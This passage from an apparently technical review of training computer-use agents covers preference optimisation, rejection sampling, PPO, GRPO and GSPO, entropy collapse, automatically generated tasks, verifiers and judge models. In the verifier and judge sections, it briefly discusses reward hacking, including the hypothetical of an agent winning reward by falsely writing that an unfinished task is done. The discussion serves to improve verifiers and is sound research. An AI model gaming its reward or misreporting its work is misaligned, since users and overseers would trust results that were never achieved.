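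Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the negative examples. That is plausible, since the supervised model had already trained on some of the corrections. But DPO also gave the model more updates and more exposure to the corrected actions. To isolate the effect of the wrong actions, the team would have needed to compare DPO with continued supervised training on the same corrections for as long. They also reported DPO scores only for OSWorld, explaining that it benefits most from this phase, so the average effect across benchmarks is probably smaller.

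The experiment also does not show what live exploration would add. The pairs were fixed before DPO began, and the model did not try new actions during training and observe the results. If a faster route existed that neither the annotators nor the earlier agent had taken, no pair could include it as the preferred example.

### Finding the errors automatically

Human correction is slow, and Xue, Peng and colleagues at Meituan (2026) replaced most of it with automatic comparison in *EvoCUA*. A model generated tens of thousands of tasks, each with a program to check the result. The agent attempted them many times, often producing both a failed and a successful run at the same task.

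The method compares the failed run with a successful one and presumes that the error is the first step where the agent acted differently although the two computers were in equivalent states. The preferred action comes from the successful run or, if nothing there matches, from a general model. Xue and colleagues also build a recovery pair for the screen after the error. The rejected response is the agent's own, which continues as if nothing had happened, and the preferred response identifies the unexpected screen and plans a repair. These are the same two kinds of pair as in UI-TARS, but made without annotators.

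The comparison can mislabel steps. Two runs may diverge because there are two good ways to do the task, and the failed run may have gone wrong much later. DPO would then train the agent to avoid a good action.

Xue and colleagues describe this stage under the heading "Reinforcement Learning", but it is direct preference optimization (DPO) on recorded runs. The verifier only sorts the runs into successes and failures beforehand. The paper leaves live RL to future work, apart from a preliminary experiment on a different model. EvoCUA-32B's score of 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified therefore comes from imitation and preference training.

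The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed on top of the previous ones, for two starting models.

| Addition | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OpenCUA-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuller set of actions | +4.84 | not needed |
| Initial imitation of about 1,000 trajectories | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| Imitation of the agent's own successes | +3.13 | +3.69 |
| DPO on its errors | +3.21 | +3.02 |
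| Second round of the last two | +1.90 | +1.82 |

The DPO gains are close to the 3.9 points that the large UI-TARS gained from human corrections. The biggest single gain, however, came from letting the model press and release keys as separate actions, so that it could, for example, hold Shift while clicking, which some spreadsheet tasks require.

Training on computer tasks also lowered EvoCUA-32B's score on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning about images, to 68.1% from the starting model's 78.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to the general data they mixed in, which lacked the written reasoning that the starting model had been trained with. OpenCUA-72B was a better match for that data, and its performance fell only a little.

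UI-TARS and EvoCUA both need a correct action to compare with the wrong one, but *PRO-CUA* (2026) does not. Its agent visits screens on its own and proposes several possible thoughts and actions, and a process reward model, which judges single steps, grades each proposal. The agent can therefore learn from a failed run even without a successful one for comparison. On three web benchmarks, this worked better than imitating only the successful runs. Its developers call the method step-level RL, and the label fits better than it does for EvoCUA because the agent learns from grades for its own proposals. But each grade is a model's judgment of a step and does not depend on whether that step led to a finished task.

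### Repeated rejection sampling

The third row of the table refers to rejection sampling, in which the agent attempts many tasks and then trains on its successful attempts. In one respect, this is already very close to RL. If J is the agent's chance of completing a task, and τ is one of its rollouts, then:

∇J = J × E[∇ log P_θ(τ) | τ succeeded]

The left side is the direction in which the weights should move to raise the success rate, and the simplest RL algorithm follows it. The expectation on the right is the direction of supervised training on the successful rollouts. The first update in rejection sampling therefore differs from the first RL update only in size. After that, RL collects new rollouts as the model changes, while rejection sampling keeps training on the same batch. Rejection sampling also ignores failed attempts, which most RL algorithms for agents make less likely.

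If every task gets the same number of attempts, easy tasks dominate the data. With 16 attempts per task, a task the agent completes 90% of the time yields about 14 successes, while one it completes 10% of the time yields one or two. Xue and colleagues therefore stop early on tasks the agent completes reliably and allot more attempts to those it sometimes fails.

Successful runs also contain wasted steps, such as clicking twice where once would do. A judge model marks these steps, and training skips them. When the filtering was too loose, agents picked up habits such as clicking the same spot endlessly. Agents also stopped too early if the training data had too many examples of declaring success, and couldn't stop if it had too few.

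In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues used rejection sampling alone on an early version of their OpenCUA-72B agent. One round with 20,000 samples raised its score by 2.61 points, and a second with 226,000 samples brought the total gain to 6.79 points. For the third round, they retrained the starting model on a million samples from all the rounds, which brought the gain to 8.12 points. Returns were shrinking, since the third round used more than four times as much data as the second to add 1.33 points.

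Even so, 8.12 points is about three quarters of the 10.67 that the full recipe added to the same starting model. More rounds of imitation might have produced part of the gain attributed to DPO in the table. The two experiments used different versions of the pipeline, so we can't tell from them how large that part is.

### When RL feeds the next round of imitation

The training cycle of UI-TARS-2, which ByteDance calls a data flywheel, feeds the RL model's good trajectories into the next round of SFT. The new trajectories come from rejection sampling or from runs in which annotators intervene live, and a validation function V marks each one as 1 (good) or 0 (not good enough). The supervised data D_SFT grows accordingly:

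D_SFT(t+1) = D_SFT(t) ∪ {new trajectories with V = 1}

As the model improves, a larger share of its trajectories passes the check, so the supervised set improves too. The rejected trajectories go into the data for continual pre-training, on the assumption that flawed runs still contain useful knowledge about software. DPO, by contrast, would treat such runs as behaviour to avoid.

This cycle makes it harder to separate the contributions of SFT and RL. Suppose an agent scores 40% after its first round of SFT and 50% after RL. Its successful runs are then added to the supervised data, and in the second round it scores 48% after SFT and 52% after RL. Judged by the second round alone, RL adds four points, but part of the eight-point rise between the two SFT scores comes from trajectories that the model could produce only because of the first round of RL.

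RL does not account for all eight points either. New human annotations arrived in the meantime, and the first SFT model could have supplied some successful runs without any RL. To separate these effects, developers would have to build two versions of the second supervised set, equal in size and covering the same tasks, one with successes from the first SFT model and the other with successes from the first RL model. The difference in performance between agents trained on the two sets would show how much RL contributed through the data.

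The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* takes its pre-RL score on Online-Mind2Web from "the SFT baseline in the final iteration", so the gap between that score and the final one measures only the effect of the last round of RL.

A later system, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, uses the RL model mainly to decide what to demonstrate next. The developers check which supervised tasks the latest model still fails, and updated teacher models produce new demonstrations of those tasks. The developers also add human recordings and extra data for weak areas. Every round of SFT restarts from the same earlier checkpoint, so one round's progress reaches the next only through the data. The resulting SFT model attempts each candidate RL task eight times, and the developers keep the tasks it completes at least once but not every time. They warn against treating their round-by-round scores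 as a controlled comparison, because the teachers, demonstrations and RL tasks all change between rounds.

*CUA-Master*, from November 2026, allows a somewhat cleaner comparison because RL on its agent happened only once, after all the SFT. The developers started with Qwen3.5-27B and ran three rounds of SFT, adding 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. After each round, they looked at where the model failed and collected data to address those failures. They then ran RL on about 12,000 tasks.

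Many of its tasks are too long for ordinary rejection sampling, which discards a whole run for one mistake. When a run fails, an annotator model estimates where it first went wrong and describes the problem without giving the solution. The system then restores the virtual machine to a saved state just before that point, and the agent tries again. On tasks that combined 40 basic operations across three applications, collection succeeded 49.8% of the time with this method, compared with 14.6% when the agent restarted from the beginning the same number of times. The system keeps only the successful branch, so the agent sees few examples of recovery and, unlike UI-TARS, does not train on the wrong actions.

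Overall, the agent's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.6% to 80.2%. Gains on the easier tasks were levelling off by the third round of SFT, and RL then added about 15 points on each of two harder benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. But RL also used its own set of 12,000 tasks. A fourth round of SFT on successful runs at those tasks would show how much of the improvement needed RL.

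When the developers used the agent itself as the annotator model, later rounds improved it only a little. Stronger annotators produced larger gains. These models had probably been through RL at their own developers, as had Claude and Kimi, whose demonstrations were used to train several of the supervised agents described earlier. An agent whose own training was entirely supervised can therefore still benefit from RL by copying a model that went through it.

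## The second stage: reinforcement learning from task outcomes

Unlike rejection sampling, RL keeps collecting new attempts as the model changes, and it usually learns from failures as well as successes. Developers of computer-use agents mainly use PPO, GRPO, GSPO or variants of them. These algorithms differ in how they turn a rollout's score into a training signal and how they limit each update.

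### One training iteration

When Yang and colleagues trained OS-Helix with RL, each round used eight tasks. The current model attempted each task eight times on live Ubuntu desktops, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. It sampled its outputs with some randomness so that the eight attempts at each task would differ and the algorithm could compare them. A verifier scored each of the 64 attempts between 0 and 1. The algorithm then converted the scores into advantages and updated the model twice. The run lasted 1,000 training steps.

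An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than one would have expected in that situation. The simplest RL algorithms, called policy gradient methods, move the weights in this direction:

g = E[Aₖ ∇ log P_θ(yₖ | cₖ)]

Here yₖ is the k-th token that the model wrote, cₖ is the context before it (the instruction, screenshots and the model's earlier thoughts and actions), and Aₖ is the advantage. Training makes the token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula with every weight fixed at 1. The two stages therefore differ in who wrote the tokens and how they are weighted.

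Sampling attempts from the current model matters more as training goes on. In experiments on maths problems, *DeepSeekMath* compared ordinary rejection sampling, which takes all its samples from the starting model, with a version that samples from the model as it trains. The two did about equally well early on, when the model had barely changed. Later, sampling from the current model was clearly better, because the starting model's samples no longer reflected what the current model would do.

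### Limiting each update with PPO

Live rollouts are expensive, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that reusing them with the plain formula often changed the policy so much that its performance collapsed. Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tracks how far each probability has moved:

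ρₖ = P_θ(yₖ | cₖ) / P_old(yₖ | cₖ)

P_old is the model that produced the rollout and P_θ is the model in training, so the ratio is 1 until they differ. PPO then maximises:

J(θ) = E[min(ρₖAₖ, clip(ρₖ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₖ)]

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.25 when the agent collected the rollouts, and its advantage is 1. Raising its probability to 0.30 brings both the ratio and the token's term in J to 1.2. Above 0.30, the term stays at 1.2, so it adds nothing to the gradient until the agent collects new rollouts. If the advantage were −1, the term would stop contributing once the probability fell below 0.20. Updates for other tokens can still move the probability past these limits.

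Taking the minimum matters when a probability moves the wrong way. Suppose updates for other tokens cut the good token's probability from 0.25 to 0.125, giving a ratio of 0.5. The clipped term would stay at 0.8 and so would not push the probability back up. The unclipped term is 0.5, which is smaller, so PPO uses it and training raises the probability again. PPO therefore ignores a change beyond the limit only if the change was in the desired direction.

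If a token with a negative advantage becomes much more likely, the unclipped term can still grow without bound and produce a huge update. Yang and colleagues prevent this with a second limit, which stops the term from exceeding three times the size of the advantage.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, while the same objective without any limit on updates averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. Replacing the clipping with a penalty for moving away from the old policy gave an average of at most 0.74.

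PPO usually gets its advantages from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from any point in a rollout. If the only reward comes at the end and the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards, each token changes the prediction by:

δₖ = V(cₖ₊₁) − V(cₖ)

At the last token, the actual reward replaces V(cₖ₊₁). If the agent opens the right settings window and its predicted chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the tokens of that action share a total change of +0.3. A standard method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE) also counts the changes that follow, with shrinking weights:

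Aₖ = δₖ + λδₖ₊₁ + λ²δₖ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the advantage depends entirely on the value model's predictions just before and after the token. With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel out, leaving the actual reward minus V(cₖ). This estimate is more reliable when the value model is poor, but it varies much more from one rollout to the next.

### Comparing attempts with GRPO

A value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes after the last token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in *DeepSeekMath*, does without one. The model attempts the same task G times, and every token in attempt i gets the same advantage:

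Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65 and each failure's about −0.38, so training reinforces a rare success on a hard task especially strongly.

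If all eight attempts have the same outcome, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the task adds nothing to the update. Verifiers that give partial credit, like those of OS-Helix, make such ties less common.

GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the supervised one. For each token, the penalty is:

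β × (P_ref/P_θ − log(P_ref/P_θ) − 1)

The expression in brackets is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the agent close to what it learned in SFT. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but developers of computer-use agents have weakened or dropped the penalty. Lai and colleagues used 0.0003 in ComputerRL, and Yang and colleagues used no penalty. Both teams still kept updates small by setting the learning rate to one tenth of its SFT value.

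GRPO saves memory but needs more rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on comparisons within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers to each maths question. ComputerRL used only 16 attempts per task and OS-Helix used eight, probably because an attempt on a live desktop takes much longer than writing an answer.

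### Crediting single steps in a long task

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. If a 47-step attempt at the theme task succeeds, a pointless click at step 12 gets the same +1.73 as the command that unpacks the archive at step 34. If the attempt fails only because of its last step, the 46 good steps before it still get −0.58.

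Comparing several attempts partly solves this. Suppose four of the eight attempts open the right settings panel and two of those succeed, while the four that open the wrong panel all fail. Opening the right panel receives a total of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.31, and opening the wrong one receives 4 × −0.58, or about −2.31. The agent learns to open the right panel even though that step has no reward of its own. A pointless click that is equally common in successes and failures is, on average, neither reinforced nor discouraged.

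With only eight attempts and dozens of steps, however, chance plays a large part. Any behavior that happens to appear in both successful attempts gets reinforced, whether or not it helped. More attempts per task would average out this noise, but each extra attempt takes machine time.

Lai and colleagues adapted GRPO to agents by treating each step as a separate training example. Every correctly formatted action that contributes to a successful rollout gets a reward of 1. Badly formatted actions and all actions in failed rollouts get 0. The advantage of step j in attempt i is:

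Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R)

R contains the rewards of all the steps in all the attempts at that task, so the method can penalise a malformed action in the middle of a successful run. Apart from such penalties, the reward still comes from the final outcome, despite the name "step-level", so an unnecessary but well-formed click in a successful run can also be rewarded.

The change also makes each step's normalized reward depend on the length of the attempts. Suppose the two successes take 10 steps each, while the six failures continue to ComputerRL's limit of 30. Then 20 of the 200 steps have a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each step in a success gets a normalized reward of +3.0 and each step in a failure gets −0.33, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 without the change. Training therefore reinforces each step of a short success more strongly when the failures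 are long.

A more fine-grained solution is to score each step separately, as PRO-CUA does on websites. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version of this for maths. A second model scored every reasoning step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

### How ByteDance adapted PPO to long tasks

PPO can also credit single steps, because a good value model's predictions rise or fall as the agent's chances of success change. In ByteDance's early experiments with UI-TARS-2, however, the value model's predictions often correlated negatively with the actual rewards, so it tended to rate attempts that would fail above attempts that would succeed. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes several remedies, most adapted from earlier work on training language models.

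Before starting RL, the team collected rollouts from a fixed policy, such as the SFT model, and trained only the value model to predict their outcomes until its predictions stopped improving. It set λ = 1 so that the targets were real outcomes rather than the value model's own estimates. On web-browsing tasks, starting RL with this value model led to higher rewards throughout training.

Long rollouts caused a further problem. With λ = 0.95, an event 1,000 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If the value model trains on such estimates, the final reward has almost no effect on its predictions for the early steps. ByteDance therefore used different values of λ for the policy and the value model, a technique called decoupled GAE. The value model can then learn from distant outcomes without passing all their randomness on to the policy.

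For the policy, ByteDance made λ depend on the length l of the sequence:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

The weights in GAE fade over roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens, which here equals 0.05l, or 5% of the sequence length. For 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.98 and the weights fade over about 50 tokens. For 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998 and they fade over about 500. Because this is only a small part of the rollout, early steps get credit mainly through the value model's predictions, which helps explain why training the value model beforehand mattered.

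ByteDance also changed the clipping range to encourage exploration. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit, so the symmetric range mainly holds back unlikely actions. ByteDance raised the upper limit but kept the lower one tight so that updates would not eliminate options too early. OS-Helix does the same, with an upper limit of 1.28 and a lower one of 0.8. A rare token that reached the upper limit in ten successive batches would become about 12 times as likely, compared with six times under the usual limit.

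Training on every kind of task at once proved unstable and too expensive, so ByteDance ran RL separately on several copies of the same SFT model. One copy was trained on finding information on the web, another on general web tasks, another on games, and another on tasks that allow terminal commands and other tools. The team then merged the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters. This works because models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have parameters close enough that averaging them produces a model that also performs well. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, the merged model nearly matched the best specialist in each area on tasks that combined several skills. The supervised stage therefore also supplied the common starting point that made merging possible, which comparing scores before and after RL would not show.

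ByteDance compared PPO with GRPO on its two kinds of web tasks and chose PPO for the main training because it produced higher and steadier rewards. The test was preliminary, though, and compared rewards during training, not benchmark scores. If the PPO runs included the improved value model, the test also compared a customised PPO with a standard GRPO.

Most other open projects use GRPO or a closely related method. Yang and colleagues list GRPO-style training in SCALECUA by Lv and colleagues, GSPO in CUA-Gym, and a step-level method in EvoCUA-1.5. The extra computation a value model requires is an obvious reason to avoid PPO, especially for teams with less computing power than ByteDance.

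### When long code actions dominate the update

GRPO clips each token separately, which can make training unstable when outputs are long. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced a method, GSPO, that uses a single ratio for the whole output:

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the ratios of all T tokens. If one token in a 500-token output becomes three times as likely and the rest stay the same, that token's ratio is 3, far outside GRPO's limits, but the ratio for the whole output is only about 1.002. GSPO applies this whole-output ratio to every token, so it clips either the whole output or none of it.

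*ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, adopted GSPO for this reason. It argues that noise in the token ratios can build up over long trajectories, and that the algorithm should limit changes at the level of the full sequence because that is the unit it rewards. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) agrees that GSPO is usually more stable but objects that a shared ratio makes the credit assigned to individual tokens less precise.

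The clipping may matter more than the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a maths experiment that kept GSPO's clipping but did not multiply the updates by the ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the full method.

Yang and colleagues ran into a different problem when they applied GSPO to OS-Helix, which can both click and run code. Each training sample contains several steps, and a script usually has many more tokens than a click. The logarithm of the GSPO ratio is a weighted average over the steps:

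log s = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) dⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of tokens in step j, N is the total, and dⱼ is the average log-ratio of the tokens in that step. If a sample contains two clicks of 50 tokens each, including their thoughts, and a script of 400 tokens, the script determines 80% of the result. Its tokens also receive 80% of the total weight in the update, although it is only one of three decisions.

Their fix, step-balanced GSPO, gives all M steps equal weight:

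log s_step = (1/M) Σⱼ dⱼ

The script and the two clicks now count for a third each. To compare the two versions, the researchers started both from the same SFT model and used the same tasks, rewards and amount of training.

| Training | Success on OSWorld-Verified | Share of actions that run code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 62.75% | 27.9% |
| SFT, then standard GSPO | 60.47% | 40.0% |
| SFT, then step-balanced GSPO | 66.44% | 26.1% |

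The choice of algorithm reversed the apparent effect of the second stage. If the team had tried only standard GSPO, it might have concluded that RL could not improve this model. If RL fails in another project, the cause may likewise be a poor match between the algorithm and the agent's actions rather than a limit of RL in general.

The drop under standard GSPO is only about eight tasks, so it could be chance. The gap between the two algorithms is about 22 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 8.3 percentage points for the gain of step-balanced GSPO over SFT. That interval accounts for the limited set of test tasks, but not for how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

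The agent probably came to prefer code because scripts were somewhat more common in the better rollouts, and their length magnified that small advantage until the agent used code where clicking would have worked better. Length alone doesn't explain the preference, since standard GSPO increases both the credit a long script gets in a successful rollout and the penalty it gets in a failed one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation identifies a source of drift but doesn't guarantee that an agent trained with the corrected algorithm will choose well between clicking and coding.

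They also argue that long scripts had too much influence over when clipping applied. This probably mattered less than how heavily the scripts counted in the update, because an average over hundreds of tokens would rarely move outside limits as wide as 0.8 and 1.28. The formula for ComputerRL's step-level GRPO also averages over steps, so that method should be less prone to the problem.

### Entropy collapse

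RL needs variety in the agent's attempts, but it also tends to reduce it. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible next choices, and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely choices have an entropy of 0.69. If training shifts their probabilities to 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.06. Some decline is useful, since a reliable agent should not choose at random between a good action and a bad one. But if entropy falls so far that all the attempts at a task are nearly identical, which researchers call entropy collapse, the attempts will usually all succeed or all fail. GRPO's advantages are then zero, and the agent stops learning even if it could still find a better approach.

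In ComputerRL, Lai and colleagues found that progress levelled off after about 180 training steps, while entropy kept falling. They tried a wider clipping range, which slowed this decline but also slowed learning considerably. Schulman and colleagues' description of PPO includes another option, adding an entropy bonus to the objective. ComputerRL's main training did not use one.

The team's own solution, Entropulse, inserts a round of SFT between two phases of RL. RL systems normally discard rollouts after using them for an update, but the researchers saved all the successful ones from the first phase. They picked successful rollouts at random for each task, about 130,000 steps in all, and fine-tuned the model on them at half the original SFT learning rate. They then resumed RL until the total reached 360 training steps.

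The saved rollouts came from versions of the model at many points in training, so they included ways of completing a task that the latest version had almost stopped using. Training the model to imitate these rollouts made those approaches likely again. Rejection sampling uses much the same data to raise the score directly, while the purpose here is to restore variety.

The SFT round raised the model's entropy but barely changed its OSWorld score. The second RL phase then added about four points. In a control run, the researchers continued RL without the SFT round, and training rewards were lower. They reset the reference model in both runs, so the reset can't account for the difference. The score rose only after RL resumed, which fits the explanation that the model needed more variety, though the additional imitation might have helped in some other way.

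The control run suggests that the second RL phase would have achieved less without the middle round of SFT, even though the score did not improve during that round. Crediting each phase with only its own change in score would therefore attribute the two phases' entire gain to RL.

Entropy does not always fall during RL. In UI-TARS-2, it often rose along with rewards during training on web tasks and games. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that visually rich, interactive environments require a wider range of strategies than written reasoning problems. The agent's thoughts on web tasks grew shorter and it needed fewer steps to complete general tasks, so it was not simply becoming more erratic.

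When UI-TARS-2 trained with terminal commands and other tools, however, its entropy fell steadily. The ComputerRL agents also combined clicks with calls to program functions, so access to such tools may partly explain the decline. Differences in training algorithm and model size could matter just as much. ByteDance used PPO with a raised upper clipping limit on a model with 230 billion parameters, while ComputerRL used GRPO with a symmetric clipping range on models with 9 to 14 billion. Falling entropy was not necessarily harmful, since UI-TARS-2's training score with tools kept rising as its entropy fell.

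## Rewards, practice tasks and the cost of live interaction

PPO, GRPO and GSPO all use a score for each rollout but don't specify how to produce it. Producing the score is often the harder problem, because desktop software has no built-in way to tell whether a user's request has been met. For RL, developers need thousands of practice tasks, a reliable way to score each one, and enough machines to run the attempts.

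### How a verifier scores a task

Suppose the agent has to save a file called notes.txt in the Documents folder with the text "Meeting at 3 pm". When the agent stops, the verifier returns 1 if the file exists in that folder and its contents match the expected text, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same whether the agent types the text in an editor or writes it with a terminal command.

A small mistake in this program changes what the agent learns. If the verifier only checks that the file exists, an empty file earns full marks (a false positive), and RL will reinforce attempts that create empty files. If the verifier requires an exact match, a correct attempt can score 0 (a false negative) because many editors add an invisible line break at the end of a file.

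Office documents need more elaborate checks. In one task that Lv and colleagues generated for SCALECUA, the agent must apply a style change to all the text in a document. The system saves the file when the agent stops. The verifier then opens it, reads the relevant property of every element that contains text, and returns 1 only if they all have the required value. The agent can therefore get the reward without saving the file itself, so this task can't teach it to save its work.

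Lv and colleagues had experts review 160 runs on their generated tasks. The experts agreed with the verifiers on 82.5% of them. The verifiers wrongly passed 11 runs and wrongly failed 17. The errors look worse among failed runs alone. In the 100 runs on OSWorld's applications, the experts counted 18 failures, and the verifiers passed nine of those. Eighteen is a small sample, but it suggests that a program can be a rather noisy source of reward, especially if another program wrote it.

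### Building practice tasks automatically

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert needs hours to write one task by hand, with its starting files and verifier. Developers therefore have language models write the tasks, files and verifiers.

SCALECUA uses three models to write and check practice tasks. A proposer writes a task and its verifier from the software's documentation. A judger checks whether the instruction is clear and the verifier's logic is sound. A checker acts on a live desktop to test whether the goal is reachable and whether the verifier scores the result correctly. If either finds a problem, the task can go back for another round. The system produced more than 24,000 candidate tasks, and Lv and colleagues kept nearly 3,000 for RL, at a cost of about one dollar per accepted task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about half of a sample and a small untrained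 model about 13%, so at least about half of the tasks are possible and most are not trivial.

The system also makes new tasks from the agent's own attempts. When an attempt fails, it finds the first step that went wrong and splits the task into easier parts, each with its own starting state and verifier. It also combines related tasks the agent can already do into longer ones. Adding these tasks to the RL stage raised the final OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%. Lv and colleagues checked the training tasks for overlap with OSWorld and found no copied instructions and almost no near-duplicates, though the tasks use the same applications as the test.

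If the same model completes a task and writes the verifier, the verifier tends to check for traces of how that model did the task instead of checking the result. In CUA-Gym, Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore use two models. The generator prepares two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task done. The discriminator writes the verifier from the task description. It can inspect the state of both machines but doesn't have access to the generator's scripts.

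The system accepts a task only if it meets five conditions:

- The script that creates the starting state runs without errors.
- The script that creates the finished state runs without errors.
- The verifier gives the starting state 0.
- The verifier gives the finished state 1.
- The verifier contains none of a list of forbidden shortcuts.

One forbidden shortcut is awarding points just because a file exists. The list of forbidden shortcuts is needed because the other four conditions would not rule this out. In the notes.txt example, the file is missing from the starting machine and present on the finished one, so a verifier that checks only whether the file exists would return 0 for the first and 1 for the second, as required.

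If a task still fails after five rounds, the system drops it. Several language models then vote on the remaining tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts them. A vision-language model judges the final screen, and if its verdicts repeatedly differ from the verifier's scores, the verifier is revised. These filters removed about 4,400 tasks and left 32,112 according to the paper, or 32,122 according to the *CUA-Gym* project page.

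The tasks cover 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites. Real websites are poorly suited to training because they require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset after each attempt. On an imitation mail site, developers can load an empty inbox for one task and a crowded one for another, and many copies of the agent can practise at once without seeing each other's changes. But the agent gets no practice with logins, slow connections or server errors.

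Wang, Lu and colleagues ran RL from the same SFT model on sets of 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The largest set produced the highest OSWorld-Verified score, and that run had not levelled off when it ended.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that neither SCALECUA nor CUA-Gym describes. A model produces a correct result and several near misses, and the verifier must give the near misses less than full marks. In one task, the agent enters a pay formula in cell D5 of a timesheet and displays the result to two decimal places. The verifier gives 1 when both parts are right, 0.5 when only one is, and 0 for the untouched sheet. This kind of test could catch the faulty notes.txt verifier even if nobody had listed the empty file as a shortcut, because an empty file is an obvious near miss.

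### Judge models

UI-TARS-2 practised on 690 real websites for which ByteDance had neither verifiers nor reference answers, so ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 as the judge too. The judge reads all the text of an attempt and the last five screenshots, then outputs a score. ByteDance trained it to judge using labelled examples and a separate round of RL. For questions with a known answer, GPT-4o compared the agent's answer with the correct one.

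On 300 attempts that people had labelled, the UI-TARS-2 judge had an F1 score of 83.8. F1 combines the share of real successes that the judge identifies with the share of its "success" verdicts that are right. For example, a judge that identified 93% of real successes and was right in 76% of its "success" verdicts would score about 84. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* reports a relatively high false positive rate but doesn't give the figure.

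Benchmark scores still rose along with the judge's rewards, and when the team inspected the rewards by hand, it found no substantial sign that the agent was exploiting the judge. ByteDance's explanation is that a failed attempt can contain many correct steps. A false positive rewards those steps along with the wrong ones, and the team believes the benefit outweighs the harm. That is plausible, but the team did not test it, for example by training a second agent with human labels instead of the judge's.

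*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judge models on four platforms, found that the judges' most common failure is accepting incomplete tasks, because they rely more on the agent's written account than on the screen. An agent trained against such a judge could earn reward for an unfinished task by writing that it had finished. The UI-TARS-2 judge might be vulnerable to this because it sees the agent's full text but only five screenshots.

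### Correcting a judge's errors

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* tries to remove the effect of such errors mathematically. The researchers trained UI-TARS with PPO, using a small vision-language model as the judge. It saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, so the agent's written account could not sway it. They set aside a third of their 7,560 practice tasks to measure how often the judge was wrong, then corrected each reward:

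r̂ = (r̃ − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

Here r̃ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. FP is the probability that the judge passes a failed attempt, and FN is the probability that it fails a successful one. The formula requires FP + FN to be less than 1, meaning the judge is more likely to pass a successful attempt than a failed one.

Suppose the judge passes 30% of failures and fails 10% of successes. The denominator is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so a "success" verdict becomes 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 and a "failure" verdict becomes −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. The average corrected reward is then right for both kinds of attempt:

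- A real success gets 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.
- A real failure gets 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

The researchers trained one version of the agent on all three operating systems together and another version for each system separately.

| Training | macOSWorld | WindowsAgentArena | OSWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Together, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
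| Together, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separately, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separately, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

In the paper's results, raw rewards raised performance on OSWorld by at least ten points, although its conclusion states that they slightly lowered it. The correction added only 1.4 points there, or about five tasks, which could easily be chance. Its gains on the other two benchmarks reached 5.4 and 8.5 points when the agents trained separately.

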